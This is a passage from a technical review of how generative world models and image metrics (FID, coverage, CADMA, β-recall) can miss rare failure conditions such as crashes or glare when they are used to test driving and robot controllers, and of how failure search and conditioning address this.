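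Without the extra weight, road users, especially pedestrians, followed prescribed paths less closely. That comparison measured how well the model followed instructions, not how many real crashes it predicted, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 86 per cent comes from the accident videos and how much from the new loss.

The false collision rates are reassuring, but they were measured on ordinary driving. The 50 clips from MM-AU show the calm period before an accident begins to develop, and the nuScenes clips show routine traffic. Neither set was chosen for near misses, where a crash looks imminent but doesn't happen. A model that predicted a collision whenever another vehicle came very close could score well on both tests.

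Accident collections could teach a video model to show crashes too often, because they select for them. Videos are included in MM-AU because something went wrong, so the dangerous moments in them usually end badly. After the researchers repeated clips of turns to balance the manoeuvres, crash clips made up 41 per cent of the training samples, far above their share of real driving. The number of crashes in the neutral model's runs therefore could not be treated as a failure rate for real roads.

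A tester can also use the model to set another road user's path instead of waiting for a dangerous one to occur. The researchers edited 158 nuScenes scenes so that a vehicle or pedestrian moved into conflict with the car. On average, vehicles moved sideways 96 per cent of the instructed distance, and pedestrians 84 per cent. A pedestrian instructed to step well into the road may therefore stop a little short, which is a softened condition in this report's terms.

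### Choosing between two actions

If a model cannot predict a crash, a dangerous action looks as good as a safe one. To test this, the researchers had a world model generate a video for each of two possible paths from the same starting image. A fixed formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort, and the path with the higher score won.

The first test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, in which two driving networks had proposed different paths and only one path was good. The chosen paths had an average benchmark score of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Every bad path scored below 0.2, so these averages imply that Vista led to the better choice in roughly 58 to 66 per cent of scenes and the neutral model in 77 to 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

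The second test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In each of six trials, the researchers picked five moments before the dummy began to cross, when a human driver continued, and five after, when the driver braked. They treated the driver's choice as correct.

| | Before the crossing (continue) | During the crossing (brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 correct | 9 of 30 correct |
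| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |

Vista's videos led the scoring formula to select driving on towards the dummy in 21 of 30 cases. In one of these cases, Vista's video showed the dummy staying at a constant distance while the van drove on, so the van never got closer to a collision. The neutral model's three mistakes all came at the last moment before the crossing, when it led the formula to select braking early.

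This is better evidence of false confidence than the collapsed runway generator provides, because here a generator's omission produced a wrong verdict on a specific action. But the test is small. Its 60 moments come from only six trials at 2 to 4 metres per second, and moments from the same trial resemble one another. A rule that braked whenever a person was close would also have done well during the crossings. The test also didn't include a controller running in closed loop, partly because the neutral model needs about 23 seconds to generate each 25-frame video.

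Missed crashes can matter more when a planner chooses among more actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner considers 20 dangerous paths, and the model has an independent 14 per cent chance of missing the crash on each, the rate at which the neutral model missed real crashes at half a second. The chance that at least one path looks safe is 1 − 0.86^20, or about 95 per cent. Real errors would not be independent, but a planner that prefers the safest-looking path will tend to choose one where the model has missed the crash.

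### Steering towards a bad outcome

The crash test generated only one video per scene, so it can't show whether Vista gives a collision a small probability or none at all. A failure search can help to separate the two. StressDream, the search that Seo and colleagues built, adjusts the starting noise in four steps:

1. Generate a video from random starting noise.
2. Ask a vision-language model, which reads images and text, whether a described event such as a collision occurs in the video. The score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no".
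3. Change the starting noise slightly in the direction that should raise the score.
4. Generate a new video and repeat, 20 times for driving and 10 times for robots.

Computing the exact direction in step 3 means working backwards through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Seo and colleagues approximate it with the direction in which the finished video would have to change.

The search could also go wrong by moving to noise unlike any the model receives in normal use. Vista's starting noise is a vector of 921,600 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The length of such a vector is almost always within two or three units of √921,600 = 960. Random draws practically never come near the all-zeros vector, even though the probability density is highest there. StressDream therefore penalises noise whose length is far from 960, whose numbers are correlated, or which has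 too much power at some spatial frequencies.

The researchers tested this penalty on a simulated car whose steering command randomly reverses with probability 0.2 at each step. Because they knew the simulation's rules, they could work out which of 5,000 runs could enter a forbidden circle. With the penalty, the search found most of the possible failures and rarely flagged safe runs. Without it, the search produced many failures that could not happen.

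On 100 robot-arm runs known to have failed, StressDream raised the share for which the world model also showed a failure from 54 to 94 per cent. The runs covered six tasks, such as pouring coffee beans and stacking blocks, and people judged the generated videos. For driving, StressDream instead measured how well each video matched the requested event, and steering scored higher than random sampling with the same budget.

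StressDream also predicted failures for some robot runs that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these runs were risky and succeeded by luck. That is plausible, since an open bag of coffee beans might spill on the next attempt, but nobody can tell how many of the predictions were false alarms without repeating the runs on a real robot.

The training data for both world models included failures. The robot model was trained on about 150 recordings per task, including unsuccessful attempts. The researchers fine-tuned Vista, the driving model, on a dataset that included dashcam collisions before they steered it. They also tried to steer the released version towards a collision, but this failed. The steered videos matched the description less well than randomly drawn videos from the fine-tuned model. In one example, the other vehicle disappeared, as the van did in the Wisconsin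 test.

This supports the Wisconsin result, because the released and fine-tuned models share an architecture but differ in training data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the fine-tuning added more than collisions, but it suggests that the released model either lacked collisions or gave them so little probability that a directed search couldn't find them.

Steering therefore finds events that the model generates too rarely, but not events it never generates, as expected from the argument about failure search. StressDream did not make beans spill from a closed bag, and Seo and colleagues present this as evidence that it keeps to what is physically plausible. But it also didn't make the released Vista model show a crash, although crashes are plausible, so a tester who finds no collision can't tell whether the action is safe or the model never learned to generate crashes.

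StressDream can miss events that the model is able to generate. It searches only near its starting point, because it moves the noise much less than the roughly 1,360 units that separate two random noise vectors of this size. The tester must also describe the bad outcome in words beforehand, which is easy for a collision but not for a failure that nobody anticipated.

### Robot models that predict success

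Robot recordings have a similar bias, because researchers often discard failed attempts. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) measures the effect on video world models by altering successful actions so that they should fail. The altered actions weaken the grip, release the object too early, let it slip while it is being carried, make the contact oscillate, tilt the wrist or move the hand too far. The paper defines optimism bias as the share of these actions for which the generated video still shows success.

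Their explanation treats the prediction as a product of two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The first factor comes from the scene alone, and the second from adding the action. Suppose the scene makes success 99 times as likely as failure, because nearly every similar recording ended well. If the weakened grip then multiplies the odds of failure by 20, success is still almost five times as likely as failure, so the model will show success about 83 per cent of the time even though it has taken the action into account.

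Across 12 configurations of robot and general video models, Yang and colleagues found that optimism bias was pervasive. Larger models did not reliably follow actions better, and good-looking video was a poor guide to whether a model followed the action. In their pilot study of four models, the table gives bias rates from 15 to 50 per cent. These rates are best treated as rough, because the table gives 35.7 per cent for a model called Happy Horse while the text gives 62.1.

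The method also assumes that every altered action would fail in reality. If a slightly weaker grip sometimes still holds the object, a correct prediction of success will count as bias. Conversely, a model that generates very poor video may score well because nobody can recognise a success in its output.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot controllers in seven world models and in a reference environment, which for most of the published comparisons was RoboTwin, a simulator with two-armed robots. They then looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving or turning an object, that made a controller much less successful, and checked whether the world models showed the same drop in success.

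Researchers chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in which the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with fresh random seeds. They tested seven world models on each pair, and the models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2 per cent). In one task, a controller's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when a bottle was turned from −60 to −80 degrees. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

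The 95.2 per cent figure partly reflects the choice of pairs. When the true drop is large, almost any error will make the drop look smaller. A model that always predicted the same success rate would understate every change, whether that rate was high or low. So the result shows the models were insensitive to dangerous changes, which is not quite the same as optimism. The practical effect may be similar, because a tester would not learn that turning the bottle matters.

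The models also showed failures at the wrong stage of a task. In a task where a robot sorts blocks by size, one controller failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of reference runs and while placing a block in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, one of the world models, these figures were 6 and 46 per cent. Engineers who relied on it would work on placing blocks when the controller mostly failed at grasping.

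Training on failures helps mainly with the kinds of failure in the training data. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports only partial improvement on weak grips and early releases when the researchers left those types out of training, and no improvement on contact oscillation in one of two test groups.

### Do predicted and real results agree?

Testers could trust failures found in a world model more if those failures also happened on real robots. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a world model's uncertainty can be used to detect a robot's failures. They trained the model to predict the robot's next observations and estimate its own uncertainty. The system raises an alarm when the uncertainty crosses a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a set of calibration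 runs to limit how often false alarms occur.

The failure detector was tested on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block and on recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables. It detected failures at a rate 3.8 per cent better than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters. It is useful for monitoring a robot while it works, but it does not involve running a controller inside the world model, finding a failure there and checking whether the real robot fails in the same way.

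StressDream offers more relevant, though indirect, evidence. Seo and colleagues took 40 successful demonstrations per task and tried to steer the world model towards failure for each. They then retrained a robot controller, giving the demonstrations that could be steered to failure a tenth of the weight of the others. The controller succeeded in 71 per cent of its runs, compared with 39 per cent when all demonstrations had equal weight, so the world model's failures must have contained some information about which actions were risky in practice. But they had trained the world model on failures from the same tasks, so the result doesn't extend to failures missing from the data.

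Other studies compare overall success rates, and the Gemini Robotics Team's world model ranked its eight controllers correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider such agreement with real robots encouraging but not enough to show that a model reproduces how controllers fail. They tested seven models against the simulator, calculating a correlation across five controllers for each task and averaging the results. The models scored between −0.307 and 0.597, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rerunning the simulator gave 0.942, so most of the shortfall did not come from random variation.

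DW05, the best model for comparing success rates, was a poor guide to where in a task controllers fail. Its correlation for the stage of failure was only 0.052, compared with 0.903 for repeated simulator runs.

Even a near-perfect correlation between predicted and real success rates would provide little information about rare conditions. Suppose eight controllers succeed in 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 90 per cent of ordinary runs, and a world model predicts these rates exactly. Suppose also that 1 per cent of real runs have glare, which the model never shows. However a controller behaves in glare, its real success rate can differ from the predicted one by at most a percentage point. The correlation would stay above 0.999 even if half the controllers failed every time they met glare.

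Controllers that drive cars should fail far less often than these robots do, so a rare condition may account for nearly all their failures. Suppose glare occurs in 1 per cent of runs, and eight driving controllers never fail in clear light but fail in 5, 10, 15, ..., 40 per cent of runs with glare. Their real failure rates then range from 0.05 to 0.4 per cent, an eightfold difference. A world model that never generates glare would give all eight a failure rate of zero, so it couldn't rank them, and the correlation between its failure rates and the real ones would be undefined.

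## How can a generator's blind spots be measured?

Testers need to compare generated images with real ones as well as comparing success rates, because success rates will not reveal a missing condition that affects one run in a hundred. Most scores for comparing the images come from research on image generation, which aims for realistic and varied pictures rather than safe controllers.

### Why one score can hide missing glare

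The most widely used score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). A developer passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the features, which are the numbers that the network computes inside itself for each image. The developer then finds the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set of features and computes

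FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where *r* marks the real images, *g* marks the generated ones and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

Suppose one feature responds to glare. Clear images average 0 on it, glare images average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If 1 per cent of real images show glare, the real mean is 0.03 and the real standard deviation is about 1.044. A generator that makes perfect clear images and no glare has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its FID is about 0.003. A generator that reproduces the glare perfectly but gets the mean of another feature wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation has an FID of 0.01, more than three times worse.

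FID can also miss much larger losses. In *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic*, Niedermeier, Mordido and Meinel (2020) took five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as the real data, then replaced them one at a time with classes from the other half. FID stopped rising after the third of the five replacements. On two other datasets it rose almost steadily.

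### Matching real images with generated ones

A single score also can't distinguish poor images from missing ones, so *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed two separate scores. In the version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), precision is the probability that a generated image falls within the support of the real images. Recall is the probability that a real image falls within the support of the generated images, so a blind spot lowers it.

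Nobody knows either support exactly, so a program estimates them from samples. For recall, it draws a sphere in feature space around each generated image, just large enough to reach that image's *k*-th nearest generated neighbour, usually with *k* = 3. Then

recall = share of real images that lie inside at least one sphere

To measure precision, the program draws spheres around real images and counts the generated images inside them. The runway study measured recall by searching for the closest image the generator could make, whereas this version of recall uses only the images that were sampled.

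One bad generated image can inflate recall. For example, with a single feature and *k* = 1, a generator might produce clear images at 1, 2 and 3 and a badly smeared one at 10. The smeared image's nearest neighbour is 7 away, so its sphere runs from 3 to 17. A real glare image at 15 counts as matched, though the generator has produced nothing like it. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, measured this effect by adding the oddest generated faces and bedrooms to normal samples, which raised recall by more than 11 per cent for faces and more than 15 per cent for bedrooms. In Niedermeier and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, recall even rose when none of the original classes remained.

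Naeem and colleagues therefore draw all the spheres around real images, which contain fewer oddities, and define two scores:

density = (1/kM) × the sum, over all *M* generated images, of the number of real spheres that contain each one

coverage = share of real spheres that contain at least one generated image

Density replaces precision. It can exceed 1, and *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found it unreliable as the number of samples grows. Coverage replaces recall and is more useful for finding blind spots. With the recommended *k* = 5 and large real and generated sets of equal size, even a perfect generator scores about 96.9 per cent. Each neighbour of a real image is then equally likely to be real or generated. The sphere around that image contains no generated image only if its nearest *k* neighbours are all real, which has probability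 1/2^k.

Coverage needs several real examples of a condition to detect that the generator misses it. In the example with one feature, suppose the real set has clear images at 1, 2 and 3 and a single glare image at 15. The glare image's nearest real neighbour is at 3, so its sphere runs from 3 to 27, and the smeared image at 10 counts as covering it. A second real glare image at 16 would shrink the sphere to between 14 and 16, and the glare would count as missing. With *k* = 5, a condition needs at least six real examples, so that each one's five nearest neighbours can come from the same condition.

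All these scores also depend on the network that computes the features. When Naeem and colleagues scored generated sounds, drawn as images, coverage was 0.020 with a network trained on photographs and 0.653 with an untrained network of the same kind. A network that has learned to recognise objects in any light might compute similar features for a clear road and a road in glare, and then no score based on those features would show that glare was missing from the generated images.

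### Does the generator produce each kind often enough?

Standard recall depends only on what a generator can produce, not on how often. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, tested this on handwritten digits. They started with 1,000 generated images of each digit, then replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with new zeros. With 90 per cent replaced, about 9,100 of the 10,000 images were zeros. Recall hardly changed until the other digits had disappeared. FID did rise during the test, and coverage fell gradually in a similar test by Naeem and colleagues.

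This insensitivity does little harm in a formal proof, but it matters to a tester who estimates a failure rate from random samples.

To take frequency into account, Alaa and colleagues use the smallest region that contains a given share of a distribution, which amounts to its most typical part. α-precision, written P_α, is the share of generated images that fall within the most typical share α of real images. β-recall, written R_β, is the share of real images that fall within the most typical share β of generated ones. If the two distributions match, P_α = α and R_β = β for every value of α and β. A summary of β-recall measures the departure from this:

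IR_β = 1 − 2 ∫ |R_β − β| dβ, with β running from 0 to 1

The method trains a network to map real images into a ball, with typical ones near the centre, so that a smaller ball around the same centre can hold any chosen share of them. To measure β-recall, it keeps the share β of generated images closest to the generated average, then checks, for each real image, whether the sphere around it contains any of the kept images.

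For the generator that makes perfect clear images but no glare, the typical region of size β contains a share β of the clear images and none of the glare, so R_β = 0.99β and IR_β = 0.99. A generator that produces glare a hundred times too rarely also scores about 0.99, while its ideal standard recall would be 1. β-recall therefore drops when glare is underweighted, but the loss of 0.01 is tiny compared with the loss from a generator's other errors. The diffusion model that Alaa and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 scored 0.501. The focus on typical images also makes β-recall less suitable for a tester who is looking for unusual ones.

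*CADMA* (2026) instead allows each generated image to match only one real image. It links every real image to the generated images in its sphere, then finds the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs. Capacity-aware coverage is the number of pairs divided by the number of real images. Suppose there are 100 real glare images and 10 generated ones. With large spheres (CADMA normally uses *k* = 70), ordinary coverage could count nearly all 100 as covered, but capacity-aware coverage can be at most 10%.

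The CADMA researchers tested coverage scores on a mixture of seven bell-curve clusters. They moved generated points from six clusters at once into the seventh, so the correct coverage fell steadily from 1 to 1/7. Several older scores stayed high even after severe losses. The average distance from the correct coverage was 0.206 for recall, 0.204 for ordinary coverage and 0.019 for CADMA. ClippedCoverage, a recent rival, came close at 0.025 and did slightly better than CADMA when the researchers replaced the lost points with outliers. Of the nine scores, β-recall had the largest average error across the four tests.

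CADMA also reports a dropping score, which is ordinary coverage minus capacity-aware coverage. The score rose as the six clusters thinned out but fell again when they vanished, because a cluster with no generated points no longer counts towards ordinary coverage. A developer who watched only this score would think the generator had improved when it had lost the clusters.

Two of CADMA's results are relevant to closed-loop testing. On photographs of bedrooms, a consistency model, which generates images in very few steps, reached a capacity-aware coverage of 0.288, while the best diffusion model reached 0.687. This fits the worry that fast generators lose variety, though the two models differed in more than speed. In the second result, raising a diffusion model's guidance strength from 1.5 to 4 improved its coverage of photographs from 1,000 classes from 0.786 to 0.826, because more images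 were realistic enough to match a real one. But the share of surplus images crowded around the same real ones more than tripled, from 0.042 to 0.145. A developer choosing by coverage would pick the stronger guidance, even though that setting could remove the glare.

### Scoring each condition separately

Suppose a reference set has 9,900 clear images and 100 with glare. A generator that covers 9,850 of the clear images and none of the glare images scores 98.5 per cent. Another that covers 9,700 of the clear images and all 100 with glare scores 98 per cent, so the generator with the blind spot gets the higher overall score. Scoring each condition separately exposes the blind spot, because the first generator scores 99.5 per cent on clear images and 0 on glare.

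Scoring each condition separately also makes ordinary coverage much better at detecting underweighting. The table applies the formula of Naeem and colleagues to generators whose images are perfect except for how often they show glare. Each generator makes 10,000 images, *k* is 5, and each image's neighbours are all of its own kind.

| Generated images with glare | Coverage of all real images | Coverage of real glare images |
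|---|---|---|
| 100 (as in the reference set) | 96.9% | 97% |
| 50 | 96.8% | 87% |
| 10 | 96.4% | 39% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 5% |
| 0 | 96.0% | 0% |

From top to bottom, the glare score falls from 97 per cent to zero, but the overall score changes by less than one point, a smaller difference than developers normally find between two generators.

Someone first has to label the images that contain glare. Alaa and colleagues suggest using their scores to check how well synthetic data represent subgroups of patients, but they leave that study for later. In driving data, a program could use the time of day and the direction of travel to work out the sun's position and find many candidate images, which a person could then check. Finding images with lens dirt or worn paint would take more searching.

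The labels also have to include combinations, such as the pairs of place and time at which the runway controller failed. Ten present-or-absent conditions make 1,024 combinations, so a reference set of 10,000 images spread evenly over them would have about ten images of each. Even if the generator covers all ten images of a combination, the true share it can cover could be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers would therefore have to choose the combinations that seem most likely to matter.

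### Finding out what is missing

Labelling works for conditions someone has thought of. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents two methods that can reveal omissions nobody had listed.

Their first method compares the average area that each class of object covers in real and generated images. A segmentation network assigned each pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to one of 336 classes, such as "person" or "fence". A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. To find out how much of such a gap could be chance, the researchers also compared two random samples of real photographs. For bedrooms, a summary score similar to FID was 5.57 between the two real samples, 22.6 for the best GAN and 428.4 for the worst.

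The generators usually left the objects out entirely instead of drawing them badly, so the images still looked good. People were more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator underproduced people more. How often a condition appears in the training data is therefore not enough to predict whether a generator will drop it. In a driving test, leaving out pedestrians would be an obvious danger. The method would be less help with a dead pixel column or a smear on the lens, since those are not objects in the scene.

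Their second method, inversion, searches for the latent code that reproduces a real photograph. The search can fail because the generator cannot make the image or because the search missed the right code. For a GAN with 15 layers, ordinary searches failed even on images that the GAN itself had made. Bau and colleagues therefore searched for an input to the later layers only. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they cannot produce an image, neither can the whole generator.

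A second network first guesses the latent code, and the search then adjusts the signals between the early layers until the output is as close as possible to the photograph. This method reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so when a person or a fence disappeared from the reconstruction of a real photograph, the generator was the likely cause. A good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the generator can produce the scene, because the early layers may never produce the signals that the search found.

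Inversion has to be interpreted differently for diffusion models. In the deterministic version, a tester can run the denoising steps roughly backwards from almost any image to some starting noise. If that noise is very unlike an ordinary random draw in its length or pattern, the model would practically never produce the image in a test.

### Replaying images that made a controller fail

A tester who has a few images that have already caused failures can check the generator more directly. For the runway generator, these could be the morning images with the side strip 110 metres down the runway. For TaxiNet, they could be afternoon images with the aircraft's shadow. The tester inverts each image, then runs the controller on both the original and the reconstruction.

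Comparing the controller's outputs on the original image and its reconstruction matters because a small visual difference may remove the failure. In the side-strip example, the network estimates −3 metres when the aircraft is 6 metres to the right. If it estimates 6 metres from the reconstruction, the generator has softened the strip enough to hide the failure. If it estimates −3 again, the generator can produce this failure, but the tester still has to find out how often it does.

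A world model needs the same check on sequences. The Wisconsin crash test in effect measured recall for one condition, since it counted how many real collisions each driving model reproduced.

The method depends on failures that somebody has already found, and those may be the least dangerous because engineers will probably have fixed them. It also becomes less useful if developers add the same images to the generator's training data, because the generator might then reproduce those images without learning the condition they show. A tester should therefore keep some failures out of that data.

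### Searching for a world model's own errors

If a simulator or other reference environment is available, a search can look for a world model's mistakes without a list of known failures. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) run the same actions from the same starting state in the environment and in the world model, then measure how far the prediction is from the actual outcome. Their program then picks the next starting state to try. Some candidates come from a statistical model fitted to the errors found so far, which can suggest distant states. Others come from changing a single quantity, such as the robot's starting position, in one of the worst states.

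On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the program could try 64 of 12,016 possible starting states. It found an error above a set threshold in 54.7 per cent of its searches, compared with 10.9 per cent for random choice. The statistical model alone reached 40.6 per cent, and the difference between that and the full program could be due to chance. The researchers then tested states next to the worst ones with new random seeds. The average error there was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around middling states, so the program had found regions where the model being tested predicts badly rather than isolated errors.

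In a task with two rooms, changing only the starting position raised the error in the predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. An average over many starts could easily hide such a case. Shi and colleagues note that their search does not estimate how common the errors are in use. Random choice or a standard search worked best on Atari games.

The search also covers only the quantities that the researchers let it vary. For example, a search over a grid of starting positions does not test the effect of glare. Researchers can compare the model with the environment only under conditions that the environment can produce. Some prediction errors are also false alarms, in which the model wrongly predicts a crash, rather than missed controller failures.

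### Do the scores predict missed failures?

Naeem and colleagues, Alaa and colleagues and the CADMA researchers checked their scores mainly against drops in coverage that they had created themselves, for example by removing digits from a set. None of these studies ran a controller, so none shows how many controller failures a given drop in coverage would hide. According to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, better-looking predictions do not necessarily lead to safer closed-loop driving.

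Alaa and colleagues linked their scores to a practical result in medicine. They used four generators to make synthetic records of Covid patients, trained a model on each set to predict who would die, and tested the models on real patients. The summary of α-precision ranked all four generators correctly. Standard precision favoured a generator whose prediction model scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, while the best model scored 0.79. The choice of score can therefore matter a lot, but four generators are a small sample, and the synthetic records were used to train models, not to test them.

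The Wisconsin study came closer to controller testing. The driving model that reproduced more real crashes also led to far better braking decisions, but the study compared only two models on those decisions. A study that convincingly linked measured blind spots to missed controller failures would need many generators, a set of failures confirmed without using any of them, and a count of how many each generator's test missed. Overall coverage would probably predict that count poorly, since losing all the glare changes coverage by only about one point.

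### When the reference set has the same gap

If a condition is missing from the reference images, its absence from the generator cannot lower any of these scores. If a condition appears in one image in 10,000, the rule of three implies that a tester needs about 30,000 independent images for a 95 per cent chance of at least one example. Coverage with *k* = 5 needs six examples, and collecting a hundred would take about a million images.

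Video frames are also far from independent. A camera recording ten frames a second collects 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, possibly all under the same cloud cover.

Nobody can list the conditions that a dataset lacks, but there is a way to estimate how often new ones will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate takes its name from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together on wartime codebreaking. A tester sorts *n* independent drives into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once, n₁. Then

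probability that the next drive is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / n

To see why, suppose we remove one drive from the dataset at random. Its kind is absent from the remaining drives only if it was the sole example, which happens with probability n₁/n. The remaining *n* − 1 drives are almost as large a sample as the full set, so the next new drive should have about the same chance of being of a kind not in the dataset.

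Suppose a team sorts 2,000 drives by light, weather and road surface, and 30 combinations occur exactly once. The estimated share of future drives that will bring a new combination is then 30/2,000, or about 1.5 per cent. Even if a generator reproduced every recorded combination at the right rate, the unseen ones could raise the failure rate by as much as about 1.5 percentage points. That is more than seven times the true failure rate of the car in the invented example, so the allowance is too large to show that the car is safe. Reducing it takes many more drives, because the lowest estimate above zero from n drives is 1/n.

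The estimate does not identify the unseen combinations or measure whether the controller can handle them. It also depends on how the tester sorts the drives. With only three kinds, sunny, cloudy and rainy, each would occur hundreds of times and the estimate would be zero, even if no drive had a dirty lens. If the tester treated every drive as its own kind, the estimate would be 100 per cent. The estimate applies only to drives like those in the sample, so a tester cannot use 2,000 summer drives to estimate how often the car will meet something new in winter.

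## Can conditioning or physics-based rendering supply the missing conditions?

The Good–Turing estimate cannot show which conditions a dataset lacks, but engineers can name many of them, such as glare, fog, a dirty lens or a dead sensor column. A conditional generator makes images of a named condition on request, and a physics-based renderer computes them from geometry, light and sensor equations, so testers don't have to wait for a random latent code to produce that condition.

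### Asking for glare by name

To build a conditional generator, developers attach a description of the conditions to each training image. A label such as "glare" becomes a short list of learned numbers, which the network adds to its internal signals. A language network converts a text prompt into many such lists. The generator can take a physical quantity, such as the sun's height in degrees, directly. It learns how images with a given description differ from the rest, so a tester can fix the description and leave the other inputs random.

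The tester can then choose how many runs to spend on each condition, however rarely the generator would produce it unprompted. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester weights each condition by its real frequency:

failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A stratified estimate of the overall failure rate multiplies the failure rate in each condition, *p*, by that condition's share of real drives, *w*, and adds up the results. The weights have to come from real drives because the tester doesn't trust the generator's own frequencies.

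In the invented example, suppose the developers test 5,000 runs in clear light and 5,000 in glare. They find no failures in clear light and about 1,000 in glare, so the estimate is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.2, which matches the true rate of 0.2 per cent. This estimate is also more precise than one from random sampling with a perfect generator. With 10,000 random runs, chance would typically move the estimate by up to 0.09 percentage points either way. In the stratified test, uncertainty about glare contributes only 0.01 points. By the rule of three, failures too rare to appear in the 5,000 clear runs could raise the true rate by up to another 0.06 points.

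Conditioning corrects for underweighting. If a generator shows glare in only one run in 10,000, the tester can request glare directly and still get the right test result, provided that the requested glare looks real.

### When the label gives no glare, or too little

A label can't create a condition that the training images never showed. If no training image was labeled "glare", the network hasn't learned what the label means, and a tester who requests 5,000 glare images may get 5,000 clear ones. The controller then passes every run, and the estimated failure rate under glare is zero. Someone has to check that the images show glare, because a report that wrongly lists 5,000 glare runs without a failure is worse than one that leaves glare out.

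A label can also cover very different images. Suppose the 1 per cent of real runs with glare divides like this:

| Kind of run | Share of real runs | Failure rate in those runs | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild glare | 0.8% | 2% | 0.016% |
| Severe glare | 0.2% | 92% | 0.184% |

If the generator produces only mild glare when conditioned on glare, the stratified estimate is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Strong guidance makes this more likely because it favours images that fit the label most obviously. Giving mild and severe glare separate labels would help, but the severe label would have only a fifth of the glare examples.

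Having few examples can itself make a condition too mild. Developers often penalise large weights in a network, which pulls the effect of each label towards zero. As a simple model, suppose glare adds 0.7 to the brightness of every pixel, and the network learns an effect δ from *n* glare images by minimising

n(δ − 0.7)² + λδ²

The second term is the penalty, and the best δ is 0.7n/(n + λ). With λ = 25, the best δ is 0.68 for 1,000 images, 0.56 for 100 and 0.2 for 10. In the earlier example of a road at 0.3 and a lane marking at 0.6, stray light of 0.7 pushed both to the maximum of 1 and hid the marking. With stray light of 0.56, which is 20 per cent too weak, the road comes out at 0.86 and the marking at 1, so the marking is visible again and the failure no longer occurs.

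### A latent code that means the height of the sun

Akinwande and colleagues published a set of stochastic world models in September 2026. The model for the colour version of the braking problem is the clearest example among them of a physical latent code. Its only latent input is the sun's altitude, between 0 and 90 degrees. The researchers recorded 13,056 frames, each labelled with the sun's altitude, on 240 drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained this generator on 150 of the drives and kept the rest for validation and testing.

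The distance to the car ahead determines a set of eight small pictures, *h*, inside the network. The sun's altitude *z* then rescales and shifts each one:

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z))h + β(z)

In feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), γ and β are each a linear function of *z* plus a constant. The network combines the eight pictures into an image, then applies the same kind of adjustment again. The state therefore controls the geometry and the sun controls the appearance. A verifier can also bound these operations easily.

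The design limits how the image can vary with the sun's altitude. Each of the two adjustments multiplies by a linear function of *z*, so before a final squashing step each colour value in each pixel has the form a + bz + cz², where *a*, *b* and *c* depend only on the distance. This curve can represent a scene that dims steadily as the sun sinks, but it can't stay level, rise sharply while the sun passes through one patch of the image, and then return to the same level. A bright spot that moves with the sun would probably appear as a broad change in brightness. Glare also depends on whether the sun is ahead of the car or behind it, which altitude doesn't determine.

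Anything the latent code doesn't explain tends to disappear from the generated images. Part of the training loss is the average absolute error, which is smallest when the output is the median of the possible values. The earlier patch of sky has brightness 0.6 in clear light and 1.0 in the 1 per cent of images with glare. If the latent code doesn't distinguish the two, the value that minimises absolute error is exactly 0.6, which includes none of the glare.

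### Was the comparison with GANs fair?

On held-out colour frames, the new generator's typical pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.191 for a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters. But Akinwande and colleagues gave their generator the true altitude of the sun for each frame, while they fixed the GAN's latent code at the centre of its range. The GAN therefore produced only one image per distance, which was compared with frames recorded at every sun altitude. To separate errors caused by the GAN itself from errors caused by the choice of latent code, they could have searched for the GAN's best code for each frame, as Katz and colleagues did when they measured recall.

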